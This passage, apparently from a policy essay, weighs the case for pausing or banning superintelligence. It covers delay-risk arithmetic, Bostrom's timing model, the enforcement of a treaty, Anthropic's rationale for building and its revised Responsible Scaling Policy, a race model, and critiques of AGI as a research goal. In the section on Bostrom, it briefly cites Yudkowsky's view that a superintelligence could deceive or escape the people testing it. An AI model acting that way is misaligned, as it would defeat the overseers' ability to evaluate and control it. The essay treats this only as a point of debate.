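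If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths, and a cut of about 0.07 points is enough. That share seems closer to what a new technology could achieve in its first years, since new drugs need trials and factories, and AI would not immediately stop wars or car crashes.

How much a delay reduces the risk matters more here than how large the risk is. If the risk is 5% and researchers can remove a tenth of it in a year, a year's delay lowers it by half a percentage point. That is too little to justify the delay if AI would end all deaths, but about seven times what is needed if AI would prevent a tenth of them. A 50% risk that nobody can reduce gives no reason to wait a year, though it may be a good reason never to build the AI.

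The calculation also treats all deaths as equal. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI could give each of them only ten more years, while the average living person has about forty left, counting years of life instead of lives lowers the 0.7 points to about 0.2.

Counting future people lowers it much further. A short delay leaves the world without superintelligence for a little longer, but extinction prevents these people from ever being born. The table shows the effect of adding 100 billion future people, roughly the number who have ever lived, or 100 trillion, the number born in a million years at 100 million births a year.

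| Deaths AI would prevent | Future people counted | Lives a year's delay costs | Lives extinction costs | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 60 million | 8.2 billion | 0.7 |
| A tenth | None | 6 million | 8.2 billion | 0.07 |
| All | 100 billion | 60 million | 108 billion | 0.06 |
| All | 100 trillion | 60 million | 100 trillion | 0.00006 |

Under the assumptions in the last row, almost any progress in safety would justify a year's delay, and decades of delay could easily be worth it. Many people reject this way of counting because they do not think someone who is never born has lost anything. It also does not straightforwardly support a permanent ban, because if superintelligence would protect humanity from other disasters, or make the lives of those 100 trillion people much better, never building it would also be a huge loss.

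### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread fear of superintelligence, argued in 2026 that people alive today should accept quite a lot of risk to get superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who will die without an operation and might die during it, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he thinks medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, then building it now lengthens the average life when

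(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If a successful AI would only add 20 years to each life, the limit falls to 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety improves. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, it is best to wait about eight months when the initial risk is 20%, and about nine years when it is 50%. When it is 5%, it is best not to wait.

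The eight-month figure depends heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that everyone has the same constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. The real death rate is about 0.7% a year, because much of the world is young and most people die late. His model therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of more than three. With the real rate in the same formula, the best wait at a 20% risk is roughly ten years instead of eight months. His assumption is more realistic for delays of several decades, because more of today's population would be old by then.

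He then considers when a pause would do the most good. He assumes that safety research speeds up greatly once an AGI exists, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them, and that it slows after a year or so. He therefore advises developers to go "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it fully. On this view, the 2023 letter asked for a pause at the wrong time. But this conclusion assumes that researchers can study the finished system safely. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could deceive or escape the people testing it, in which case the best time for research would also be the most dangerous.

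Bostrom's comparison with surgery also omits consent. A surgeon may not operate without the patient's consent, even if the odds are good. Most of the Americans in the institute's poll wanted proof of safety first, and nobody has asked the rest of the world. People's interests also differ. As Bostrom says, someone old or seriously ill has more reason to hurry than someone young and comfortable.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) had already found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even bigger gambles, since they ignore future generations. That is a good reason not to leave the decision to the head of a lab, even one who sincerely fears extinction.

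Bostrom does not claim to have settled when superintelligence should arrive. He deliberately leaves future people out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and in what appears to be his reply to a reader of the LessWrong version, he says he would not endorse that stance all things considered. He also cites his 2003 paper, where he showed that very long delays can be worthwhile for humanity's future if they make extinction less likely.

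### China and enforcement

The most common objection to a halt is that China would carry on. If superintelligence kills everyone regardless of who builds it, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, beating China gains nothing. The objection holds only if an American system would probably be safer than a Chinese one, or if whoever controlled a safe system would use it to dominate everyone else. Both are plausible enough that anyone who thinks superintelligence might be controllable should oppose a long pause by the United States alone.

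A short pause by the leading country or company is easier to defend, because the leader can use the time to take extra precautions and still be ahead. Bostrom considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause, but he estimates that the current lead is only a few months. A pause longer than that lead needs an agreement.

Supporters of a halt therefore want a treaty. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, told his followers that the obvious course was to stop training new frontier models and negotiate a deal with China. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, said that China is worried about extinction too and that giving up early on diplomacy is a "loser attitude". Common Dreams quotes both. China does have the same reason as America to avoid extinction, but this does not show that its government believes in the danger strongly enough to stop, or would trust America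 to stop as well.

According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. But the domestic pause would start without them. The signatories of the 2023 letter had a better approach, at least in theory, because they asked for a pause that included all the key actors. A law could do the same by taking effect only when China accepted matching limits.

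An agreement to halt development would achieve little if nobody could check compliance. Training a frontier model currently takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, which is hard to hide, and Bostrom suggests that inspectors could verify that the biggest data centres are idle. This should work for a pause of months or a few years. Over a longer period, better algorithms would allow the same training with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban research into better algorithms, but a researcher can do that work on a laptop or a whiteboard, and policing it would need far more surveillance than inspecting data centres.

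Bostrom worries that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. He also points out that governments might exempt their armed forces, which would move AI work into secret military projects. These objections are much stronger against a permanent ban than against a short pause. Someone who believes extinction is nearly certain might still accept the surveillance needed for enforcement, but if the risk is 1%, enforcement could easily do more harm than it prevents.

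### A sudden jump, and weak forecasts

A halt could also make progress more abrupt when it ended. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, the first lab to restart could train a much more powerful system than any before it, and society would have had no experience with the versions in between. For example, if training became ten times cheaper during the pause, a lab with the same budget could immediately attempt a run ten times as large.

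Governments could reduce this danger by lifting the limit in stages, with safety tests at each stage. They could also restrict chip production, though this would hurt many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The objection is weakest against a pause of a few months, because chips and algorithms would have little time to improve.

Some people reject all these calculations because they consider the forecasts of extinction too unreliable to act on. Grace has little faith in the numbers from her own survey. But unreliable forecasts do not show that the risk is low, and the labs also rely on a forecast when they assume they will be able to control what they build. For someone who thinks AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by only 0.07 percentage points, so the estimates could be badly wrong and still justify the delay.

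A more serious weakness is that the surveys collect estimates of how large the risk is, whereas the case for delay depends on how much a year of waiting would reduce it. Bostrom simply tries a range of annual reductions, from zero to 99%. Anyone who calls for a halt should therefore explain what safety researchers would do with the time and why it would work. The 2023 signatories at least tried, by proposing to spend six months writing rules, but the 2025 statement's condition of "broad scientific consensus" sets a standard without explaining how researchers could meet it.

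Bostrom also warns that an unheeded call for a pause can look like a false alarm later. The 2023 signatories faced this risk because the labs went on to train much stronger models and humanity survived, though the letter never predicted a disaster by any particular date. But he thinks a failed call could also bring more money for safety research, because funding research is more acceptable than stopping development.

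## Anthropic's argument for building what it fears

People who want a halt but do not expect one still have to decide what to do, and Anthropic's founders decided to build the technology themselves. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company's fullest explanation of that decision, states that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI to be reliably honest and harmless, and that competition could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems, perhaps catastrophically. Anthropic might prefer the transition to powerful AI to take centuries, but it wants to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for".

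In a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes, and that appears to be Anthropic's own, the company calls its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", it would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave the frontier to others. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. A careful developer with frontier models can do safety research that outsiders cannot.
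3. Such a developer can also set norms that other labs copy, and influence the law.
4. These benefits outweigh the harm of adding another competitor.
5. So careful people should build.

How much a careful lab can achieve depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, which Anthropic admits it does not know. If existing methods are nearly good enough, other labs would probably manage too, and Anthropic's existence matters little. The argument for building is strongest if safety is hard but achievable, because a lab that finds good methods and spreads them could then make a great difference. If safety is impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic writes that its job would then be to gather the evidence and warn others. Anthropic also warns that a hopeless situation might look like an easy one until very powerful systems exist, so a lab may not notice in time that it should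 stop.

### Whether powerful AI was coming anyway

Anthropic's evidence in 2023 was mostly that the computing power behind the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year and that larger models had become predictably better. The company expected computing power to increase roughly another thousandfold over five years, and it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%.

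But a trend like this continues only if people keep paying for it, and Anthropic's founders helped start it. The company says that several of them worked out the "scaling laws" in 2019 and used them to justify training GPT-3 at OpenAI. These laws describe how models improve with size and data. Critics within the AI safety movement think this history undermines the argument. They say the founders created much of the race that they later gave as their reason for competing. The founders published the scaling laws and the GPT-3 results, which other labs could use to decide what to try. Google's executives refused to invest heavily in language models even after GPT-3, and changed their minds only when ChatGPT appeared. The critics guess that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

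Some defenders reply that it was good for language models to arrive early, because a later start with faster chips would have made progress more abrupt. They say a long pause might have the same effect. Critics answer that the language model boom made chipmakers invest more, so faster chips came early too. The defenders admit this but still expect a more gradual transition. Neither side has measured these effects, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

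The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway has become stronger over time. It was doubtful in 2019, when hardly anyone outside OpenAI was training such large language models. By the time Anthropic was founded in 2021, OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, and one more company could not have prevented the race by staying out. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2025 had better grounds for the claim than its founders had when they scaled up GPT-3 at OpenAI.

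Even if AI is "coming anyway", people can affect how fast it comes. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* criticises people in AI safety for taking on enormous technical problems with enthusiasm but giving up on slowing AI because it looks difficult. It is far from obvious that slowing AI is much harder than making superintelligence safe before anyone builds a dangerous version. Rivals may also be more willing to wait than the argument assumes. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying in September 2026 that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

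### What a lab at the frontier can do for safety

Anthropic gives several reasons why safety researchers need large models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise its own training according to written principles. Researchers need to know how well their methods work as models grow. And if future models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that proving it would require research on large models. Much of this research involves retraining the models and examining their inner workings, which an ordinary customer's access does not allow.

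These are good reasons for safety researchers to have large models, but much weaker reasons to sell them or to have the world's best. A lab a year behind its rivals could probably do most of the same research. For a while Anthropic behaved as if it agreed. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to deploy it only when its lead over publicly available models had narrowed. But frontier models are extremely expensive, so a lab that wants to keep training them needs customers and investors, who want the best product.

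According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical forum post, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Some employees have replied that staying behind had been a strategy, never a commitment. Anthropic promises in *Core views* only to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, which supports their reply. But people who invested or took jobs because of what they heard in conversation still have a fair complaint.

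Andy Matuschak, in a note titled *Anthropic*, objects that the company's *Core views* does not discuss incentives at all. The company's founders, funders and employees all have strong reasons to speed up, and he thinks that anyone who claims they will resist owes readers a long explanation. He also asks why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research.

By June 2026, Anthropic's model topped the rankings. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who proposed that the lab with the best model should let everyone else use it but not use it for frontier research itself. Howard opposes slowing AI down. He objects that Anthropic says it worries about AI systems improving themselves, yet keeps its best model for that work. His proposal would not stop progress, though, because a rival could use the model to build a better one and overtake Anthropic.

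### Norms and laws

Anthropic has better evidence that it influences other labs. In announcing a new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original in 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Other companies and governments might have taken these steps anyway, but the order of events fits Anthropic's account.

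Paul Christiano had recently become a trustee of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors when he wrote *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He also expected company policies to make regulation easier, because lawmakers could build on existing practice. But he did not think voluntary action was enough, and he believed that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

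Critics reply that Anthropic has used its influence to weaken regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. Anthropic opposed letting the state enforce safety rules before any harm had occurred and opposed a new agency to oversee them, arguing that the field did not yet have established best practices. It cautiously supported the bill after amendments, but the governor vetoed it. Critics point out that makers of aircraft and medical devices have to satisfy a regulator before they sell anything.

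In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a plan to ban state AI laws for ten years, which helped people who wanted regulation. He also argued that state laws should focus on transparency and avoid being "overly prescriptive or burdensome". So a frontier lab can influence the law, but Anthropic's influence has done more for disclosure than for limits on what companies may build.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model of an AI race to examine the harm that another competitor can do. It appeared in a journal in 2016.

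In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with e = 1 thinks it is as bad as a disaster.

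Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Every team then chooses the same safety level and wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the loss are equal:

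s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If µ/(e × n) is more than 1, where n is the number of teams, all teams choose total safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n), which rises with the number of teams. If µ and e are both 1, adding a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%.

Adding teams also always increases the danger if every team knows every other team's capability, but it can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The table applies the paper's formulas to an enmity of 0.5. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

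| What each team knows | µ | Risk with two teams | Risk with three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 56% | 63% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 53% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 5 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Everyone's capability | 5 | 9.7% | 14.0% |

Real labs test each other's public models and publish the scores, so they probably know a good deal about each other's capabilities, except those of unreleased models. This is a problem for a company that wants to join the race to make it safer.

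However, Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same attitude to risk, while Anthropic's argument is that it is more careful than the others. If one team instead always takes full precautions and µ is 1, it can never score above 0, and a rival with no precautions can never score below 0, so the careful team never wins. If µ is 5, it beats a single reckless rival 32% of the time, so careful teams can matter in a race where skill counts for a lot. The model also leaves out shared safety research and regulation, so it cannot show whether they would make up for the extra competition.

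### How much extra competition is too much

A calculation with invented numbers shows when it helps to join the race. Suppose the risk of catastrophe without the company is 20%. If the company joins, it has a 0.3 chance of finishing first, and the risk is then only 12% because it is careful. Otherwise a rival finishes first, and the risk is 20% plus the amount d that the added competition contributes. Joining the race makes no difference overall if

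0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × (20 + d) = 20

which gives a d of about 3.4 percentage points. If the added competition raises the risk by more than this when a rival wins, the company does harm, even though it really is much safer than its rivals.

The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to about 0.9 points if the company has only a 0.1 chance of finishing first, or if the chance stays at 0.3 but commercial pressure raises the company's own risk from 12% to 18%. If the founders could have reduced the overall risk from 20% to 18% by staying at their old lab, starting a company does harm once the competition adds about 0.6 points.

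Shared safety research strengthens the case for the company. If competition adds 6 percentage points to the rivals' risk but shared research removes 3, the total risk is 19.7%, slightly lower than if the company had never existed. Nobody knows the real figures, so people can agree on all the published facts about Anthropic and still disagree about whether it should exist.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

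Much of the benefit in this calculation depends on the company being far more careful than its rivals and staying careful when that becomes expensive. Anthropic wrote in *Core views* that it planned to publicly commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, was supposed to be that commitment.

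The RSP consisted of conditional promises. If a model became capable enough to give serious help with a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined the early levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely for later. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic reaffirmed its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024.

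Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to stay in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

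The difference between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do is largest for the most dangerous systems. If an AI could do the work of large teams of top researchers, Anthropic thinks its developer should make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that the AI is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research, log and analyse all its critical development work, test the model's behaviour and publish a report that an outside expert has reviewed. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

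Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one developer cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove the risk is high. Governments have moved slowly, and some of the safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research institute, considers its own highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

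Anthropic says the old RSP pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Version 3 adds a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models, along with public safety goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as binding.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the revision he led. He points out that Anthropic always had the right to change the RSP, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Some of that impression came from Anthropic's own staff. A commenter in the post's LessWrong discussion recalls that in almost every conversation on the subject, employees had called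 the RSP an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, subtitled *A Matter of Trust*, lists many commitments that Anthropic abandoned, including a promise not to proceed when it would be dangerous. In the LessWrong version, Yudkowsky responded that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy "the faintest, tiniest" bit. He asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. One reader then reasonably asked where he had said so in advance.

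Karnofsky is right that the RSP allowed revisions, but the critics have the stronger argument. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and the most likely reason it would hurt was always that competitors would continue. Anthropic had warned about competitive races in *Core views*, six months before it published the RSP. It writes in version 3 that the situation in which it would have to pause alone "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before having to keep it. Doing so openly in advance was better than ignoring the policy when the time came. And if pausing alone would make the world less safe, Anthropic is right not to promise it. But it could have reasoned this way in 2023, before people took jobs or defended the company because of the pledge.

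The change weakens the case for building. If Anthropic will not stop unless its rivals do, it can be safer only by taking precautions that still let it keep up with them. The 12% in the invented example should then be closer to 20%, though it need not reach 20%, because the company sometimes gives up money for safety. Bau (2026), a computer scientist who had found Anthropic's rationale "convenient", thought the case for self-restraint much clearer after the company withheld its Mythos Preview model that April. But he was praising one decision, and the RSP was supposed to make such decisions predictable. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026.

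### Whether to join

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he accepts most of the case against the labs. He thinks the technology they are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He does not believe that any developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence, or that the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. The only viable justification he sees for building the technology is that someone else might build it instead.

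Carlsmith supports the right kind of global ban on developing superintelligence until people understand much better how to do so safely. When a reader asked why he had not signed the 2025 statement, he said he was still thinking about what kind of public support it should require. He has continued to write about such restraint since joining Anthropic, speaking only for himself, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

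Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. Its staff can study frontier models and share the results, and people may take its warnings about danger more seriously than most. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he admits that one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

He also denies that people should work only at organisations that do good overall. As a rough rule, an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is doing, so a job at a harmful company does harm. But someone who makes a dangerous product safer may do good even at a company that should not exist, unless the work mainly helps the company sell more of the product.

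An employee can also argue that if she didn't take the job, someone else would. Suppose an engineer joins a lab to make its models more powerful, and the next candidate would have been nine-tenths as productive. She then adds only a tenth of an engineer's work to the lab. But the rejected candidate may go to a rival, and then the industry gains a full engineer. The argument also reduces the good she can claim to do. Carlsmith is harder to replace, since few people have thought as long about the philosophy of AI risk. This strengthens his case for joining, but it also means that he cannot excuse any harm he does by saying that someone else would have done it.

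Even if someone is replaceable, it may be wrong for them to take part. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. A utilitarian would say that George should accept, because the weapons would then be developed more slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning treats the answer as obvious, as if it did not matter that George would be doing the work himself. Safety researchers at AI labs are in a better position than George, because their own work is meant to prevent harm. An engineer who trains more powerful models is in a position much closer to George's.

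Jaan Tallinn has used a similar argument to defend his early investment in Anthropic. He says that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, so Anthropic would have found ordinary venture capital without him. He spends the proceeds of his AI investments on safety, and he expects the money to be most needed if AI advances quickly. But he concedes that investors known for caring about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit. A venture capitalist could not have replaced his reputation among people worried about AI. Wei Dai, another longtime participant in debates about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest partly because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour.

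Tallinn also accepts that the criticism has force if investors should choose as though deciding for everyone who reasons as they do, since a hundred such investors may make a difference even when one does not. Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to labs and finds that it does not require Anthropic to shut down, because some competitors say they would keep racing whatever others did. That answer is weaker for employees, because labs compete for a small number of skilled researchers, and progress might slow noticeably if everyone who feared the technology refused to work on it. But the labs would also lose the people most likely to object to something dangerous.

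Employees may find it hard to judge Anthropic's argument fairly once their money depends on it. A commenter asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares in the company when part of his job might be to say that a model is unsafe. He replied that the conflict of interest is real, but that the money could support good causes as well as his freedom and family. He would accept the shares for now and keep thinking about the question. An Anthropic employee said that the value of his shares hardly affected his decisions. Another commenter replied that people do not notice everything that influences them.

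Carlsmith says he will leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake. Others have already left, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026. One employee who joined in 2021 has a written list of things that would make them quit, including a severe or wilful violation of the RSP. After version 3 of the policy was released, a critic asked what could still count as such a violation if the company could rewrite the policy whenever it became too burdensome.

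## Objections to AGI as a goal that do not rest on extinction

Anthropic and the people who want a halt disagree about what to do, but both start from the fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Other critics object to AGI for reasons that would still hold if the risk of extinction were zero. Some think AGI is a bad goal for research. Others mainly want companies to answer for the harm their present systems do, and suspect that talk of extinction makes this harder.

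*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument against AGI as a research goal. Its 16 authors include two researchers at Google and Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee Google's research on ethical AI. They describe six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals. People who never mention AGI also fall into these traps, and the authors claim only that talk of AGI makes the traps worse. Some of the traps are faults in how people talk about AGI, and people could correct those faults without giving up the goal.

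### Faults in how people talk about AGI

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that people who mention AGI often fall for an "illusion of consensus", assuming they want the same thing because they use the same word. OpenAI and Microsoft define AGI differently, for example, but a minister who hears both companies promise it may think they are promising the same product. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think arguments about the meaning of privacy have helped that idea keep up with new technology, but that people who talk about AGI usually skip the argument.

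Vague words make bad science easier, a trap that "Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" calls "supercharging bad science". In one of the paper's examples, researchers presented a model's ability to link objects in a picture to the wider scene as evidence of "imagination". Unless they define imagination, it is hard to say what result would have proved them wrong. A claim that a model shows signs of general intelligence has the same problem.

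"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a moral or political choice as a technical one. People who decide which abilities count as intelligence are also partly deciding which abilities are worth having. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical measure of "universal intelligence". It adds up how well a program achieves its goals across all the environments a computer could simulate, giving more weight to the simpler ones. The formula does not consider whether a skill is useful to anyone.

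Researchers could correct all of these faults and still aim for AGI. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind separated several meanings of the term and proposed levels of AGI, like those for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that this approach partly avoids the traps and admit they cannot rule out better versions.

The "goal lottery" is harder to classify. It occurs when researchers adopt a goal because of luck or money instead of merit. Many try to top the rankings on popular tests, for example, because this brings money and prestige, even though a model may have seen the answers in training and its score may reveal little about how well it works in practice. The paper also criticises OpenAI for defining AGI by economic value, which is a fair complaint about that definition. But people can adopt a good goal for bad reasons. Neural networks became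 popular again in the 2010s partly because the available chips happened to suit them, and they turned out to be very useful.

### Faults in the goal itself

"Generality debt" is the trap most clearly built into the goal. The name comes from technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that cause more work later. Developers who want a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for and how well it has to work. The paper lists eight meanings of "general", including being able to do many tasks and being able to handle data unlike anything in training. A developer might want one of these without the other.

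Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that engineers cannot properly test a universal system under "standard operating conditions" because it has none. A company that sells software for reading chest X-rays can test it on X-rays from the hospitals that will use it, but the maker of a general assistant may not know that a hospital is using it to read X-rays. A better definition of AGI would not solve this, because the difficulty comes from wanting one system to do everything.

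The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is that the people who will live with the technology, and experts in other fields, have little say in what it is for. The paper cites image software that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and reports that such errors were still happening more than eight years later. That software was not an attempt at AGI, so the example is weak evidence about AGI in particular.

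The argument about cost is stronger. Companies are pursuing AGI with so much computing power that even leading universities cannot compete, so a few companies set the goals. This might change if somebody found a cheaper method. Until then, who makes the decisions matters much more for a system intended for everyone than for one that reads X-rays.

### Three recommendations and two replies

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them, and include more people in choosing them. A specific goal might be to detect a certain cancer earlier than radiologists do, which outsiders could check. Pursuing many goals would mean sharing computing power among different approaches instead of putting most of it into AGI. The people choosing would include users, experts in other fields and the workers who label training data.

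If the field must have one overarching goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. This is vaguer than any definition of AGI the paper criticises. One possible reply is that this goal at least makes people argue about what is good for them, but that reply also suggests that a broad goal can be useful.

DeepMind's history supports that view. Its founders set out to build AGI, and the company later made AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and for which Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. The founders did not need an agreed definition of AGI to recruit good researchers or keep them working together for years. But the AlphaFold team had a very specific goal, and a regular contest in protein prediction showed how close they were to reaching it. A vague goal can hold a laboratory together while more precise ones guide the daily work. That is a good reason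 to reject the demand that researchers drop AGI, but it does not address the demand for specificity.

The other strong reply is that systems that do many kinds of work already exist, whatever they are called. The same language model can translate a contract, write software and explain a blood test. A field that had funded only specific applications might not have built such a model. But the existence of these systems makes generality debt more urgent, because people already use them for purposes their makers never tested. Dropping the word "AGI" would not get that testing done. The paper makes a strong case for clearer goals but a weaker one for abandoning AGI, since most of the traps would remain without it.

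### Accountability for present systems

Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors made a blunter objection in 2023. Their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" compared language models to parrots because the models string words together without understanding them. The organisers of the 2023 pause letter cited the paper to support their demand, and within days Gebru and her co-authors published a reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded after leaving Google.

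They accused the signatories of worrying about imaginary "powerful digital minds" while companies were exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They also thought talking about AI as if it were a mind shifts blame away from the companies: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

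The authors wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, tell people when media is synthetic, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers and the moderators traumatised by filtering the systems' output.

DAIR's statement overstates its disagreement with the AI pause letter. It claims that the letter addresses none of the harms already happening, including the spread of synthetic media, yet it endorses the letter's proposal for watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media. The letter also asked for developers to be liable for harm. The statement's complaint about the letter's emphasis is fairer. The statement also denies that the AI race is inevitable, calling it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". On this point DAIR is closer to the people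 who want a halt than to Anthropic, whose case for building assumes that powerful AI is coming anyway.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) develop this objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. They accept that AI poses long-term risks, but object to the reasoning of longtermists, who think that our effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, and of people who treat superintelligence as certain to arrive. They argue that if everyone assumes superintelligence is coming, the debate is about how to align it with human values, and nobody asks what kinds of AI people want.

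This is a good criticism of labs that use inevitability as an excuse. It does not apply to Yudkowsky or to the signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement, who want governments to prevent superintelligence.

Loi and colleagues also criticise longtermists for false precision. Probabilities of extinction come from people's judgement, because nobody can observe a thousand worlds that build superintelligence and count the survivors. Multiplying such a guess by trillions of future lives gives a result that outweighs any present concern. They add that the calculation only looks neutral. Everyone opposes extinction, but the calculation tends to leave out rights and dignity because they are hard to express in numbers.

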